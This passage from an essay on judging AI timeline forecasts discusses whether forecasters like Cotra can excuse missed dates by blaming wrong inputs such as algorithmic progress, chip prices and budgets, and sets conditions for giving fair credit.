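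The excuse is less convincing when a forecast relies on a few parameters. If the growth rate largely determines the date, a forecaster who got the growth rate wrong got most of the forecast wrong. Relying on a few parameters isn't a flaw in itself, since the simplest input-driven model has only a requirement, a starting level and a growth rate.

Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought she should have used distributions that change over time instead of fixed halving times. Alexander thinks distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when each assumption changes, and that this analysis would have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

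That seems unlikely if the analysis had kept Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, because faster progress alone then does not move her medium-horizon date. Without the limits, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress moves the date from 2043 to about 2037. The analysis would have had to vary the limits as well as the rate, and modellers tend to vary the assumptions they already doubt.

Using distributions for the inputs would still have made the forecast better reflect the uncertainty about early dates. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. If it arrives by then, her forecast gets a logarithmic score of −2.53, while a wider forecast with a 20% chance would get −1.61. If it doesn't, the wider forecast scores slightly worse, at −0.22 against −0.08. Forecasters who give a distribution for an input have also already allowed for being wrong about it, so they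 have less reason to use a wrong input as an excuse afterwards.

### When to give credit

A forecaster can fairly claim that only the inputs were wrong if the mapping from inputs to dates was published before the outcome and the evaluator leaves it unchanged. Cotra published hers in full, including the spreadsheet. But most of the calculations that move her date or Davidson's to around 2030 also change the mapping. Crox's average of 2030 includes a lower compute requirement, and the medium-horizon date of 2029 requires removing a limit that Cotra chose deliberately. With the mapping unchanged, the medium-horizon anchor gives 2036.

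The real inputs should come from someone who measured them for another purpose. Epoch AI's figures for training compute and chip prices meet this condition reasonably well. Crox's estimate that AI could automate 2.5% of research tasks does not, because it is his own judgement and he used it to set the requirement. Algorithmic progress falls in between, since published estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold a year. An evaluator should choose one estimate before calculating the date, or report the dates for the whole range.

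Correcting only the errors that hurt the forecast would make almost any model look better than it is. Cotra's figures for the largest training run of 2025 are an example. Correcting only her price-performance, which was too low, moves her medium-horizon date about 20 months earlier. Correcting only her budget, which was too high, moves it about 15 months later. Someone who wanted to defend her could mention only the first error, but correcting both moves the date by only about five months.

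Successful forecasts need the same examination as failed ones. Tetlock's experts avoided this by excusing only their own near misses. Anyone who excuses Cotra's date because its inputs were wrong should also admit that her compute figure for 2025 was accurate because two wrong inputs offset each other. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil should not get full credit for his mapping, because he expected affordable hardware to come much sooner than it has.

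Finally, a forecaster remains responsible for any input that was part of the question. Hansen offered several emissions scenarios because his job was to model the climate, not to predict how much methane people would release. The hub that coordinated the COVID-19 teams gave them their assumptions about vaccines. But Cotra set out to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, so forecasting budgets, chip prices and algorithms was much of her task. Errors in those forecasts count fully against her date, even if they don't count against her compute requirement. The tournament's superforecasters cannot use the excuse for their forecast of a $35 million training run, because they were asked to predict that input.
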